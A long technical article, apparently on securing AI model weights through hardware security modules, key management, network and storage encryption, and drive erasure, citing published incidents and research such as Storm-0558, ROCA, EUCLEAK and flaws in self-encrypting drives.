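Level 3 is the usual target for HSMs. The device needs a strong enclosure and must erase its unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover. Operators have to log in as individuals rather than just in a role such as "administrator". Secret keys can't enter or leave in readable form over an ordinary connection. The laboratory also checks that abnormal voltages and temperatures don't undermine the device's security, because attackers sometimes use them to make a chip malfunction.

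Microsoft calls the Integrated HSM "engineered to meet" Level 3, and on its blog the phrase links to NIST's list of products still awaiting a decision. Its technical overview is less careful and describes the chips as meeting the standard. The published record supports the more cautious wording:

- On 27 March 2026, the "Microsoft HSM Cryptographic Module" first appeared on NIST's list, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), which tracks the list day by day. The independent audit of the Integrated HSM has the same name. The entry was at the fee-collection stage, which, as NIST explains, a product reaches after the laboratory has finished testing and recommended a certificate.
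- From 6 April until at least 17 June, it was waiting for a reviewer.
- On 10 August, it was under review, as sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) records.
- On 30 November, it was no longer visible in NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

The disappearance may mean that NIST has issued the certificate, but it isn't proof, because companies choose whether to appear on the list and 9 of the 181 entries that day were hidden. A buyer who needs a certified device should ask Microsoft for the certificate number and check that the certificate covers the firmware version in use. Azure's central services are a safer choice for such a buyer. Managed HSM and Key Vault Premium have run on validated firmware in all public Azure regions since June 2025, according to *Azure Managed HSM and Azure Key Vault Premium are now FIPS 140-3* (chenkaren, 2025).

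A certificate is based on laboratory tests of the module, which don't cover the customer's access policy or the cloud software that passes requests to the HSM. The tests can't rule out bugs in the module. The international standard behind FIPS 140-3 has a section on side channels, but NIST brought FIPS 140-3 into force without approving any tests for that section. A certificate also applies only to specific versions, so an operator who installs an urgent security fix may be running uncertified firmware until NIST approves the new version.

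### Keys outside the provider, and keys that need several people

With an ordinary cloud key service, the provider runs the HSM that holds the wrapping key. Some customers don't want to rely on the provider's promise not to use it, particularly if a foreign government could give the provider orders. They can keep the wrapping key in their own HSM, outside the provider's data centres. The provider's key service then forwards each unwrap request to the customer's HSM, which returns the data key or refuses the request. *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, reposted on thenote.app, announces such an option for Azure. AWS and Google Cloud also offer external keys.

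The customer can stop all future unwraps by disconnecting its HSM, and it gets its own record of every request. However, it must keep the HSM available, because no server can load the model if the HSM or its network connection fails. External keys also don't let the customer take back a data key it has already released. A provider that can read the server's memory can copy the data key, or the weights themselves, after a legitimate unwrap. External keys are therefore most useful in combination with confidential computing.

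A single employee of the weight owner might also be dishonest or lose control of their account. Requiring several people to approve an operation reduces this risk, and one way to enforce this is to split the key mathematically. For example, suppose the secret key is 42 and the arithmetic again uses remainders after division by 101. The owner picks a random number, say 17, and gives person *x* the share 42 + 17*x*, so the first three people receive 59, 76 and 93. The first and third can subtract their shares to get 34, divide by 2 to recover the 17, and subtract it from 59 to get 42. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is some random number that would have produced that share.

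Splitting a key into shares works well for backups, but whoever controls the computer that recombines the shares can copy the key. For everyday use, it is better to keep the key whole inside an HSM and require signed approvals from, for example, three of five named people. The protection depends on their accounts being separate. If one administrator manages the laptops all five use to approve requests, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account may control all the approvals.

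Requiring human approval for every unwrap is impractical, because servers restart at night and new ones start up when demand rises. A sensible arrangement lets approved machines unwrap keys automatically, but requires several people to approve changing the access policy, exporting a key or giving a new kind of machine access. Policy changes need this approval because a single administrator could otherwise remove the other rules.

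### How keys have got out

In the best-documented key theft, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for signing logins. Microsoft's email service accepted any login token with a valid signature, so the group could make its own tokens and enter almost any account. In May 2023, it began reading email at 22 organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

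Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced the keys in that system by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. No alarm warned anyone that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software let it open accounts at businesses and government departments. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log available only to customers who paid extra.

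Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how the group had got the key, including that the group had a quantum computer. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know. It had said publicly that the key probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, but it never found a dump containing the key. An HSM would have prevented such a leak, because the key would not have been in the program's memory. But nobody can be sure that an HSM would have prevented the theft, because nobody has established how it happened.

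The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping such keys in isolated systems, with HSMs where feasible, though it accepted that traditional HSMs may not be able to handle some workloads. Putting an HSM in every server could help. The Board also recommended several measures that would limit the damage after a theft. Providers should replace keys automatically and often, perhaps monthly, and restrict each key to as few customers as possible. They should also log all access to keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. For weights, the equivalent is to use a separate data key for each checkpoint and keep a record of every unwrap for at least as long as the weights are valuable.

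A thief doesn't always need to get a key out of the hardware. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and its security depends on nobody being able to work out the primes. In 2017, Matus Nemec and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (ROCA) that a software library from the chip maker Infineon chose its primes badly. Each prime had the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

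where *M* is a fixed, public product of small primes. Only *k* and *a* were secret, and together they were far less unpredictable than a properly random prime. An attacker could recognise a weak public key almost instantly. Finding the primes behind a common 2,048-bit key would take one processor core up to 100 years, so 1,000 cores would need about five weeks. The flaw affected security chips in laptops and Estonia's national identity cards.

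Devices with the faulty library had passed certification, including under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. Keeping the private keys inside the chips did not protect them. Owners can't easily detect this kind of flaw in advance, but they can prepare by making sure they can replace their wrapping keys quickly. If a flawed device wrapped data keys with RSA, the owner should replace the data keys too, because a thief could have copied the wrapped keys earlier.

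In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found a side channel, EUCLEAK, in another Infineon library. When the chip produced an elliptic-curve signature, the time it took for one calculation depended on a secret number. Roche opened a YubiKey, a small device for logging in, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes with equipment costing about €11,000. He could then calculate the private key from the recordings. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security evaluations. It also affected older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM.

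EUCLEAK requires physical access, so it is less worrying for an HSM in a locked room. But that requirement is a reason not to put an HSM in every server, because many more staff handle ordinary servers than need to touch a central cluster. Tamper protection should make such an attack harder, but the owner should check whether the chip has been tested specifically for side channels, since a FIPS certificate won't confirm that.

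### Misusing a key without stealing it

An attacker who takes over a machine that is allowed to load the model can send the wrapped data key to the HSM and ask for it to be unwrapped. The HSM will unwrap it, because the request comes from an authorised machine and asks for a permitted operation. The wrapping key is still secret, but the attacker now has the 32-byte data key that decrypts the checkpoint and can use it on any computer, even after the owner discovers the break-in.

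Keeping a signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) gives the owner a better chance of recovering from a breach. Storm-0558 could forge tokens on its own computers because it had a copy of Microsoft's signing key. If the key had existed only in an HSM, the group would have needed continuing access to that HSM, and Microsoft could have logged its requests and cut it off. This protection is weaker for encrypted model weights, because an attacker who gets the HSM to unwrap their key once may be able to decrypt and copy them.

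Microsoft's Integrated HSM can prevent software from reading a key, but it can't distinguish a customer's program from the same program under an intruder's control. The customer still has to decide which programs may use the key, and notice when one behaves oddly. Microsoft therefore goes too far when it claims that the chip provides "true customer control enforced by silicon, not policy" and that security no longer depends on operational discipline.

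Some precautions take little work. The owner can give the right to download the encrypted checkpoint and the right to unwrap its key to different accounts wherever possible, so that an attacker has to compromise both accounts. It can also compare the number of unwraps with the number it expects. If 50 servers each restart once a week, the log should show about 50 unwraps a week, and an extra one from an unfamiliar machine is worth investigating immediately. Making each unwrap depend on attestation takes more work, but it stops an attacker from using stolen credentials on their own machine. Attestation gives less protection against an intruder who breaks into an approved server after it has started, because the measurements taken at start-up will still be correct.

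## Encrypting network and storage traffic at full speed

Once a server has the data key, it still has to decrypt a terabyte of weights, and it may then exchange data with other servers for as long as the model runs. A network link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes (GB) per second. If one processor core can encrypt 5 GB per second, a plausible speed for a recent server core with built-in AES instructions, keeping up with the link would take ten cores for outgoing traffic and another ten for incoming. Keeping up with AWS's newest card, at 1.6 terabits per second, would take 40 cores in each direction.

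Most servers don't send data at full speed all day, so encryption takes much less processing power on average than it does at full speed. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) reports that encrypting and decrypting messages in software took about 0.7% of Google's processing power, and that moving the work to network cards saved 0.5%. AI clusters are a harder case because they keep their links much busier than an average server does.

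A fixed circuit can keep up because AES repeats the same short sequence of steps on every 16-byte block. A designer can lay those steps out one after another, so that a new block enters on each clock tick while earlier blocks are still moving through. At a billion ticks per second, one pipeline encrypts 16 GB per second, and four can handle a 400-gigabit link.

### The number that must never repeat

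The 12-byte number that AES-GCM must never reuse with the same key is called a nonce. From the key, the nonce and the data, the engine produces the ciphertext and the tag in three steps:

1. It uses AES to encrypt the nonce combined with a block counter. Each result is 16 bytes of random-looking data, and together they form the keystream.
2. It combines the keystream with the data to make the ciphertext. No block depends on the one before, so the engine can process many at once.
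3. It calculates the tag from the ciphertext, a secret number *H* that depends only on the key, and a mask that depends on both the key and the nonce.

The receiver recalculates the tag and discards the data if the result differs from the tag that was sent with the data. The tag can also cover information that the sender leaves unencrypted, such as a port number.

A small example shows what a repeated nonce gives away. The arithmetic again keeps only remainders after division by 101. Suppose the keystream is 58, *H* is 7 and the mask is 20. The sender encrypts a number by adding 58, and the tag is the ciphertext × 7 + 20. Using the same nonce for two messages gives:

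| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 25 | 40 |
| Ciphertext | 83 | 98 |
| Tag | 96 | 100 |

An eavesdropper subtracts the ciphertexts and gets 15, the same difference as between the original numbers. If they can guess that message A is 25, perhaps because it is a standard file header, they know that message B is 40. The tags differ by 4, so 15 × *H* must leave a remainder of 4, and only *H* = 7 fits. The eavesdropper can now add 1 to any ciphertext sent under that key and 7 to its tag, and the receiver will accept the altered message. Real AES-GCM uses 128-bit numbers and a longer formula, but a repeated nonce causes the same two failures, so an attacker could read some of the weights and change them in transit.

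Choosing nonces at random is risky at high speed, because random numbers eventually repeat. NIST therefore allows at most 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random nonces per key. At that point the chance that any two match is about one in 8.6 billion. A 400-gigabit link that sends 1,500-byte packets, the usual maximum on Ethernet, sends 33.3 million of them per second, so the card would reach the limit and need a new key about every 129 seconds.

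Engineers can avoid this by using a counter as the nonce. At the same packet rate, an 8-byte counter would take about 17,500 years to run out. However, if a card resets and restarts the counter from zero with its old key, it will repeat the nonces it has already used. AWS keeps readable keys only in memory that loses its contents without power, which reduces this risk.

Netdev (2024), slides from a Linux networking conference, explains that Google's network cards instead take the nonce from a precise clock on the card, and warns that adjusting the clock could repeat a nonce. At full speed, packets leave 30 nanoseconds apart, so setting the clock back by a millisecond would put about 33,000 packets at risk of reusing a nonce if they all used the same key.

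### One packet through Google's network card

Google needed a separate key for each connection because many internal users share its machines. Its network cards had to support millions of connections at once and 100,000 new ones per second. TLS, which protects websites, ties the card too closely to the operating system's record of each connection and doesn't work with every kind of traffic. IPsec, an older standard for encrypting network traffic, works on network cards, but the cards usually store the details of every connection in a table. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh calculate that a table for 10 million connections, at 256 bytes in each direction, would take up about 5 GB of memory on the card.

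Google's protocol, PSP, avoids the table for incoming packets by recalculating each key when a packet arrives:

1. The receiving server asks its card for a key. The card calculates one from a secret device key and a 32-bit connection number.
2. The receiving server's software sends the key and the connection number to the other server over a connection that already has protection, such as TLS.
3. When the sending server has data to send, its software gives its card the packet and the key together.
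4. The sending card encrypts the packet and adds the connection number, the nonce and the tag. It can leave the port numbers readable, so that Google can still monitor which programs use the network.
5. The receiving card reads the connection number, recalculates the key, checks the tag and decrypts the packet.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, software must not be able to read the device key from the card, and operators usually replace the key daily. The card keeps the previous key so that open connections continue to work, but programs have to reconnect before the next replacement.

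The sending keys are less well protected because the server's software supplies them with each packet. An intruder on the sending server could copy them and decrypt packets that an accomplice had recorded from the cable. The added risk is limited because the intruder could probably read the same data on the server, but the keys do expose traffic sent before the break-in if the connection is still open. Some cards also let the server request the key for any connection number. The Linux kernel documentation calls for drivers for such cards to discard both device keys at start-up, because the previous operating system might have obtained some of the keys, and on a rented bare-metal server that system could have been another customer's.

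Google reports that combining PSP with a technique that avoids copying data in memory tripled the throughput of 1-megabyte messages, although Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh don't separate the two effects. Google also wrote a software version of PSP so that new cards could communicate securely with older machines. The Linux version has no software fallback, works only with TCP (the usual protocol for reliable connections), and leaves encryption off until the operator enables it. A smaller provider that buys PSP-capable cards therefore doesn't get encrypted traffic automatically.

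### One disk write through a Nitro card

AWS calls its remote volumes EBS. To the server, a remote volume looks like an ordinary NVMe drive, but the "drive" is a Nitro card. Suppose a training program saves a checkpoint to one with encryption turned on:

1. The operating system sends the checkpoint over PCIe to the card, one block at a time and unencrypted.
2. The card encrypts each block with the volume's data key. AWS's key service holds the wrapping key.
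3. The card sends the ciphertext across the network, and the storage servers save it in that form.
4. When the program reads the checkpoint, the card fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and returns readable blocks over PCIe.

The card encrypts local drives similarly, but it generates their keys itself and never releases them. It uses AES-XTS, which keeps each block the same length and so leaves no room for an authentication tag.

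The last three versions of AWS's networking card encrypt everything they send to a server with a compatible card. AWS claims that this has no effect on network performance and no "practical impact" on storage, but gives no measurements for either. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) states that no system or person can access customer data on encrypted local drives or remote volumes, and that its service terms include the restrictions on its staff. If model weights were stolen, a contract might entitle their owner to compensation, but it couldn't recover the weights.

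Google Cloud describes offload processors that check storage commands before the commands reach third-party drives. It also describes Google-designed drives whose controllers manage the keys and encrypt the data. Some slower drives, including boot drives, instead use software encryption on the server, which requires the key to be in the server's memory.

Azure Boost moves the same kinds of work onto Microsoft's hardware, but some encryption is optional. Azure normally encrypts a disk's contents when they reach the storage service. An option called encryption at host makes the host server encrypt them first. Customers can also encrypt traffic between virtual machines, though not with every machine size. A buyer should ask Microsoft which of these tasks Azure Boost performs, whether the readable keys stay on its hardware, and whether the advertised storage speeds apply with encryption on.

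### Application, card or drive

A company can encrypt its weights in its own program, on the offload card, or on the drive. In this table, "stopped" means the attacker gets only ciphertext.

| Attacker | Application | Offload card | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who takes a drive | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, unless the key is with the drive |
| Someone who taps a cable or controls a router | Stopped | Stopped between compatible cards | Not stopped |
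| Intruder on a remote storage server | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Intruder who controls the offload card | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Intruder on the customer's server | Not stopped, and can often copy the key | Not stopped, but usually can't copy the key | Not stopped, but usually can't copy the key |

Encrypting in the application protects against the most attackers, and it is fast enough for a checkpoint. Decrypting 1 TB at 5 GB per second per core takes 200 core-seconds, or ten seconds on 20 cores. Azure Boost takes longer than that to load the file from remote storage, so the cores can decrypt it as it arrives. The company should therefore encrypt the checkpoint with its own data key before uploading it, and treat the provider's encryption as a second layer.

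The same approach uses far more computing resources for traffic between servers during training, which can continue at high speed for months. That traffic also needs protection because, in common forms of large-scale training, each server stores only part of the model and fetches the other parts over the network at every step. Someone who taps the right cables could collect the weights without accessing a checkpoint.

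### Training networks that bypass the processor

AI clusters usually move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's processor. Encrypting data in the application works poorly with RDMA because the destination's processor would have to decrypt the data but takes no part in the transfer, as Taranov points out in a 2021 presentation to the OpenFabrics Alliance. Application encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from recording a valid request and sending it again.

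The card or the network therefore has to encrypt the data. Network cards that could apply IPsec to RDMA over Ethernet have been on sale since 2020. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains that IPsec has trouble with large numbers of separate encrypted connections. A cluster of 1,000 servers has 499,500 possible pairs, and a program may open many connections within each pair. MACsec, an alternative, encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. It scales more easily and prevents someone who taps a cable from reading the data, but each switch along the route decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so an attacker who controls a switch can read everything that passes through it. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, is working on security designed for these networks.

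Encryption can also be added to existing programs without changing them. Engineers at a later Netdev conference presented a design in which an offload card takes over a program's unencrypted RDMA traffic and applies MACsec before the traffic reaches the cable.

AWS has its own RDMA network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the machines that automatically encrypt traffic to each other. In May 2026 the list included AWS's main GPU machines for training, from P4d to P6, and its Trainium machines, from Trn1 to Trn2u, but the page did not specify whether this encryption covers EFA. AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* doesn't mention encryption. CloudThat, a cloud training and consulting company, writes that the Nitro System enables encrypted communication over EFA, but it is a secondary source. Nitro cards probably do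 encrypt EFA traffic between the listed machines, because they also carry that traffic. A customer should still get AWS to confirm this in writing for the exact machine type. The newer P7 and Trn3 machines support EFA but were not on the May list, so the customer needs to check them separately.

Avoiding EFA is an impractical precaution for most large models. In an example from NVIDIA's *EFA (RDMA over AWS Fabric) on EKS*, a small language model split across servers took about one second to begin answering with EFA and about 98 seconds over ordinary TCP.

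Google encrypts customer data as it passes through the switches in its data centres. For AI clusters, however, Google Cloud was less specific in 2024, saying only that some machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms". Customers can't judge how strong that protection is without knowing what method it uses, which machines it covers and where the keys are kept.

Many of Azure's large GPU machines use InfiniBand, a specialised network whose standard doesn't include encryption. Unless Microsoft confirms that it has added encryption for a particular machine type, an owner should assume that an insider who taps the cables could read the training traffic.

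### Finding the gaps

AWS encrypts all traffic between its data centres, so any unencrypted traffic is most likely to be inside a single data centre. Automatic encryption between servers works only if both servers are of a type that supports it, are in the same region, and are on the same private network or directly connected ones. Traffic that passes through a load balancer may lose this protection. According to AWS's *Encrypting data in transit*, the shared file system FSx for Lustre also encrypts traffic only from machine types that support it.

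For years customers had no way to check this encryption, as an old answer on the AWS re:Post forum told one of them. In November 2025 AWS introduced VPC Encryption Controls, which add an encryption status to the log of each network connection. A status of 0 means the traffic was unencrypted, 1 means Nitro hardware encrypted it, 2 means the application did, and 3 means both did.

AWS's *Introducing VPC encryption controls* demonstrates the log with two clients requesting the same unencrypted web page from one server. The log showed a 1 for the client on an M7g machine and a 0 for the client on a T4g machine. AWS's post describes the T4g as not based on Nitro, but the T4g came out in 2020, and AWS has said that every type it has launched since the beginning of 2018 is built on the Nitro System. Whatever the explanation, "built on Nitro" doesn't guarantee encrypted traffic, and a customer should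 check the machine type. One command lists every type that supports this encryption. A setting described in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Fleet adds new encryption attribute for instance type selection* (2025) also restricts automatic purchases to those types.

The customer has to create new logs to get the encryption status, because AWS doesn't add it to existing ones. After fixing the gaps, they can switch to a mode that blocks resources that can't encrypt. AWS's *Enforce VPC encryption in transit* lists eight allowed exceptions, including internet gateways and Elastic File System, a shared file service where a team might well store checkpoints. Since March 2026 the feature has cost at least $0.15 an hour for each private network in use, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces VPC Encryption Controls to Enforce Encryption in Transit* (2026). That is about $110 a month per network, which is trivial compared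 with the value of a large model.

A clean log is useful but limited evidence of encryption. For some connections to its own services, AWS assumes that traffic on port 443 is encrypted and doesn't inspect it. A status of 1 is AWS's report on its own hardware, and customers can't confirm it by tapping the cable. AWS also doesn't explain how the log treats EFA, so a clean log doesn't show whether training traffic is encrypted.

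A customer of a smaller provider may be able to arrange a direct test, sending a long, distinctive pattern of bytes between two servers over the training network while the provider records the traffic at a switch. If the pattern appears in the recording, the traffic was readable at that point. If it doesn't, the customer should still ask whether the switch was decrypting traffic internally, as it would with MACsec, because a recording made on the outgoing cable wouldn't show that.

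## Protecting and erasing stored weights

A checkpoint may stay on a drive for years, and the drive will eventually leave the data centre. Encrypting the weights protects them from theft and also lets the owner erase them quickly, because nobody can read the data once every copy of the key is gone. Engineers call this cryptographic erase.

### How AES-XTS encrypts a disk

A disk stores data in sectors, usually of 4,096 bytes, and each sector has to produce exactly 4,096 bytes of ciphertext. That leaves no room for the nonce and tag that AES-GCM adds. Most disk encryption therefore uses AES-XTS, which varies the encryption according to the address of the data. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, set out the formula. A sector contains 256 of AES's 16-byte blocks. For block *j* of sector *N*:

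mask = E(key 2, *N*) × α^*j*

ciphertext = E(key 1, data ⊕ mask) ⊕ mask

E is ordinary AES encryption. The symbol ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Multiplying by α shifts the mask's bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, flips four fixed bits. To make the masks for a sector, the drive runs AES once for the first, and the other 255 take almost no computation.

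The arithmetic with remainders after division by 101 shows the effect. Suppose that E multiplies by 5, that α is 2, and that adding and then subtracting the mask replaces the two ⊕ steps. The server stores the number 25 twice in one sector:

| | Block 0 | Block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 25 | 25 |
| Mask | 10 | 20 |
| Data + mask | 35 | 45 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 74 | 23 |
| Ciphertext, after subtracting the mask | 64 | 3 |

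A thief who reads 64 and 3 can't tell that the two blocks hold the same number. Without the masks, both would have become 24, and repeated patterns in a file would have been visible.

If an attacker copies the 64 into block 1, the drive decrypts it by adding 20, dividing by 5 and subtracting 20, which gives 17. This is wrong, but the drive has no tag to check it against, so it returns 17. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, in which NIST approved the mode, states that the mode does not authenticate the data.

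In AES-XTS, changing any part of a 16-byte ciphertext block makes the whole block decrypt to random-looking bytes. If each weight takes one byte, an attacker who does this replaces 16 weights with random values, and the model may still run. An attacker can also save a ciphertext block and later write it back to the same address, where it will decrypt to the old data. The application encryption recommended in the previous section detects altered blocks because AES-GCM includes an authentication tag. It would still accept a complete older checkpoint with its original tags, so the owner should store the current version's hash separately and check the checkpoint against it before loading.

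The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who copies the encrypted disk twice can therefore see which blocks changed between copies, though not what they contain.

### How much data one key may encrypt

The 2018 edition of the XTS standard from the engineering body IEEE let one key encrypt up to 2^64 blocks, a limit that NIST considered very difficult to reach. The draft of the 2025 edition lowered the maximum to 2^44 blocks. At 16 bytes per block, that is about 281 TB, enough for 281 checkpoints of 1 TB each.

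The limit exists because two blocks may, by chance, become identical after the drive applies their masks. An attacker who finds such a pair, and can both write to one of the two locations and edit the ciphertext, could make the other location decrypt to anything they like. For n blocks, the chance of such a pair is roughly n²/2^128, which is about one in a trillion at the new limit.

Brož and Sedláček don't oppose the limit, but they object that the draft did not publicly explain a change that would make most existing products non-compliant. They also point out that the limit doesn't protect against an ordinary thief, who takes a drive once and never returns to alter it. The limit is more relevant to cloud storage, where an attacker might have repeated access to the same encrypted volume. In September 2026, NIST published a draft that adopts the IEEE's 2025 edition and clarifies the limits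 for each key, with comments due by 16 October, according to NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026).

### Drives that encrypt themselves

A self-encrypting drive's controller contains an engine that encrypts everything with a media key, even if nobody has set a password. If the owner sets one, the drive uses it to lock the media key, much as a wrapping key protects a data key. The owner can then change the password without rewriting the data, or erase the drive by having it delete the media key.

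The Trusted Computing Group has published two main ways to manage the keys:

- Opal divides a drive into ranges, each with its own media key. One password can unlock several ranges, and several passwords can unlock the same range. The drive stores the locked keys permanently. To erase one range, it generates a new media key for that range.
- Key Per I/O leaves key management to the server. The server loads keys into the drive, and each read or write command carries a tag that selects one of them. The Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* recommends it for drives that several customers share. The drive never stores the keys permanently and loses them when the power goes off.

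With either method, the drive decrypts data for the server as long as it has power and the right key. Disk encryption therefore protects the data from a thief who takes the drive away, but not from an intruder whose account has permission to read the file.

### What two researchers found inside nine drives

Opal specifies what a drive must do but includes no reference design for encryption, so each manufacturer designed its own. In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of nine solid-state drives from Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk, whose makers together produced roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They assumed that the attacker had the switched-off drive but not the password.

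Some of the drives also supported ATA security, an older password lock that was meant only to control access and doesn't require encryption.

| Drive | Main finding | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100, MX200 | Password has no connection to the media key | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | A key of all zeros unlocks every range | Compromised |
| Sandisk X600 | The same fault in most configurations | Probably compromised |
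| Samsung 840 EVO | Sound Opal design, but one ATA setting is unsafe and old keys may survive | Depends |
| Samsung 850 EVO | Sound Opal design, but one ATA setting is unsafe | Depends |
| Samsung 950 PRO | Same design as the 850 EVO, with few owners likely to use ATA security | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3, T5 (portable) | Password has no connection to the media key | Compromised |

The MX100 is an example of the basic mistake. The drive stored everything needed to recover the media key, and its firmware only checked that a hash of the password matched a stored hash before unlocking. Meijer and van Gastel used a debugging tool to make the comparison always succeed, then unlocked the drive with an arbitrary password. In a sound design, the drive would calculate the unwrapping key from the password, so skipping the comparison would not unlock it.

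Crucial had fixed this flaw by the MX300, but every password on that drive unlocked the same master key. When Windows set up its BitLocker disk encryption, the drive also saved copies of the master key under a password of 32 zero bytes. BitLocker increased the risk to ordinary users because, by default, it turned off its own encryption on any drive that advertised built-in encryption.

The lack of an authentication tag in AES-XTS caused a practical problem in the T5. The researchers had no copy of the drive's firmware, but a maintenance command let them read and replace the encrypted record where it kept its keys. They saved the record before and after setting a password, then copied one 16-byte block from the old version into the new one. The drive accepted the altered record and unlocked. A thief wouldn't normally have the old record and so couldn't use this attack, but it proved that the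 password did not protect the media key.

The most worrying result for erasure is that old copies of the key record can survive on the drive. Flash memory wears out, so a drive spreads its writes around, often storing a new version of a record in a new place while the old version remains. On the 840 EVO, about one in 20 updates to the key record left an old copy behind, usually for no more than a week of office use. Old copies on the X600 could last much longer. If a surviving copy contains an unprotected media key, the data can still be decrypted after the current copy is deleted.

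These were consumer drives, and the manufacturers issued or prepared firmware updates for the models they still supported. Seagate told CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its enterprise and Opal drives had certified protection against such attacks. The study also focused on locks, although it checked whether the drives generated a new random media key during an erase. It still had a considerable effect on cloud providers, because the kind of firmware that mishandled passwords is also responsible for deleting keys. OCP (2025), the Open Compute Project's specification for a new key system, cites the study when explaining why providers generally don't trust cryptographic erase and destroy their old drives by default.

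Meijer and van Gastel advised adding open-source software encryption on top of the drive's own. They argued that self-encrypting drives lost their speed advantage once processors gained AES instructions, and that outsiders can check software more easily. Encrypting a checkpoint in the application follows that advice. The providers also wanted trustworthy drives, since they have to dispose of them.

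### How L.O.C.K. assembles the media key

Google, Microsoft and several drive makers have worked on an open design called L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management). Slides introducing it at the 2024 Future of Memory and Storage conference described existing drives as inconsistent in quality, tedious to audit and extremely hard to fix after installation.

L.O.C.K. extends Caliptra, the root of trust from the section on starting a server. It puts Caliptra inside the drive's controller as a "key management block", separate from the processor that runs the drive's firmware. The media key then depends on several other keys:

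- The epoch key belongs to the drive and has two parts. Drive firmware keeps the soft part in flash memory. The chip derives the hard part from random numbers in fuses and from its own unique secret.
- The owner's key comes from whoever owns the data. Under Opal, a password can protect it, and under Key Per I/O, it can be the key that the server sends.
- Further parties may each have a key as well. The drive stores these party keys in locked form, and each opens only with an access key that the party keeps elsewhere.

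To unlock a range of the drive, the parts work in this order:

1. When the power comes on, code fixed in the chip derives the hard epoch key and places it in a hardware vault. No firmware can read the vault.
2. Each further party checks the drive's certificate, encrypts its access key so that only the key management block can read it, and sends it through the server. The block uses the access key and both epoch keys to unlock that party's key.
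3. Drive firmware gives the block the soft epoch key and the owner's key.
4. The block mixes everything into one secret:

 media secret = F(soft epoch key, hard epoch key, owner's key, party keys)

5. Drive firmware fetches the wrapped media key from flash and passes it to the block, which unwraps it with the media secret and writes it straight into the encryption engine.

Drive firmware handles a wrapped key at the start and a label at the end. The label tells the engine which part of the drive the key is for. The firmware never has access to the media key, so a bug like the one in the MX100 would not expose the data. Changing a comparison in the firmware can't supply a missing part of the secret. Alternatively, the block can calculate the media key directly from the media secret instead of unwrapping a random one.

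The designers also considered an attacker who takes over the key management block's firmware. In AES-GCM, the circuit performs the same operation to encrypt and decrypt, combining the input with a keystream. Malicious firmware could therefore use the circuit to "encrypt" the wrapped media key and receive the real one. To prevent this, L.O.C.K. wraps a random media key in a second, inner layer, using a simpler AES mode in which the two operations differ, and the hardware sends the decrypted result only to the vault. A gap remains because the firmware briefly handles a random media key when the block first generates it, before wrapping it.

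### What becomes unreadable when a key is gone

Every arrow in this chain points one way, so destroying a key makes everything that depends on it unreadable.

| What someone destroys | What becomes unreadable |
|---|---|
| The media key in the encryption engine | Nothing permanently, because the drive can load the key again |
| Every wrapped copy of a random media key | The range that it encrypts |
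| Every copy of the owner's key | All ranges that depend on it |
| Every copy of a further party's key, or of the access key that opens it | All ranges that depend on that party |
| The soft epoch key | The whole drive |
| The fuse values behind the hard epoch key | The whole drive |
| The chip's unique secret | The whole drive, which also loses its built-in identity |

The soft and hard epoch keys protect the same data, but the hard key can be erased more reliably. The soft key is stored in flash, where an old copy might survive, as one did on the 840 EVO. To destroy the hard key, the drive blows every fuse in the slot that holds the key's random number, so all 256 bits read the same. OCP considers the original value highly difficult to recover after that, even for an attacker who opens the chip.

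Each hard erase uses up one slot of fuses, which can't be reset, and the manufacturer provides between 4 and 16 slots. When they are all used, the owner can permanently switch the drive to a mode that uses zeros in place of the fuse number. The drive still works, but the owner can then erase only the soft key. Anyone who buys a used drive for valuable data should ask how many hard erases it has left.

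Afterwards, the provider can check the state of both epoch keys. It sends the drive a random number, and the key management block returns a signed statement containing that number and the state of the keys. The random number prevents a dishonest drive from replaying an old statement. Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen (2025) claim in *OCP LOCK Integration* that this lets a drive prove cryptographically whether it contains user data.

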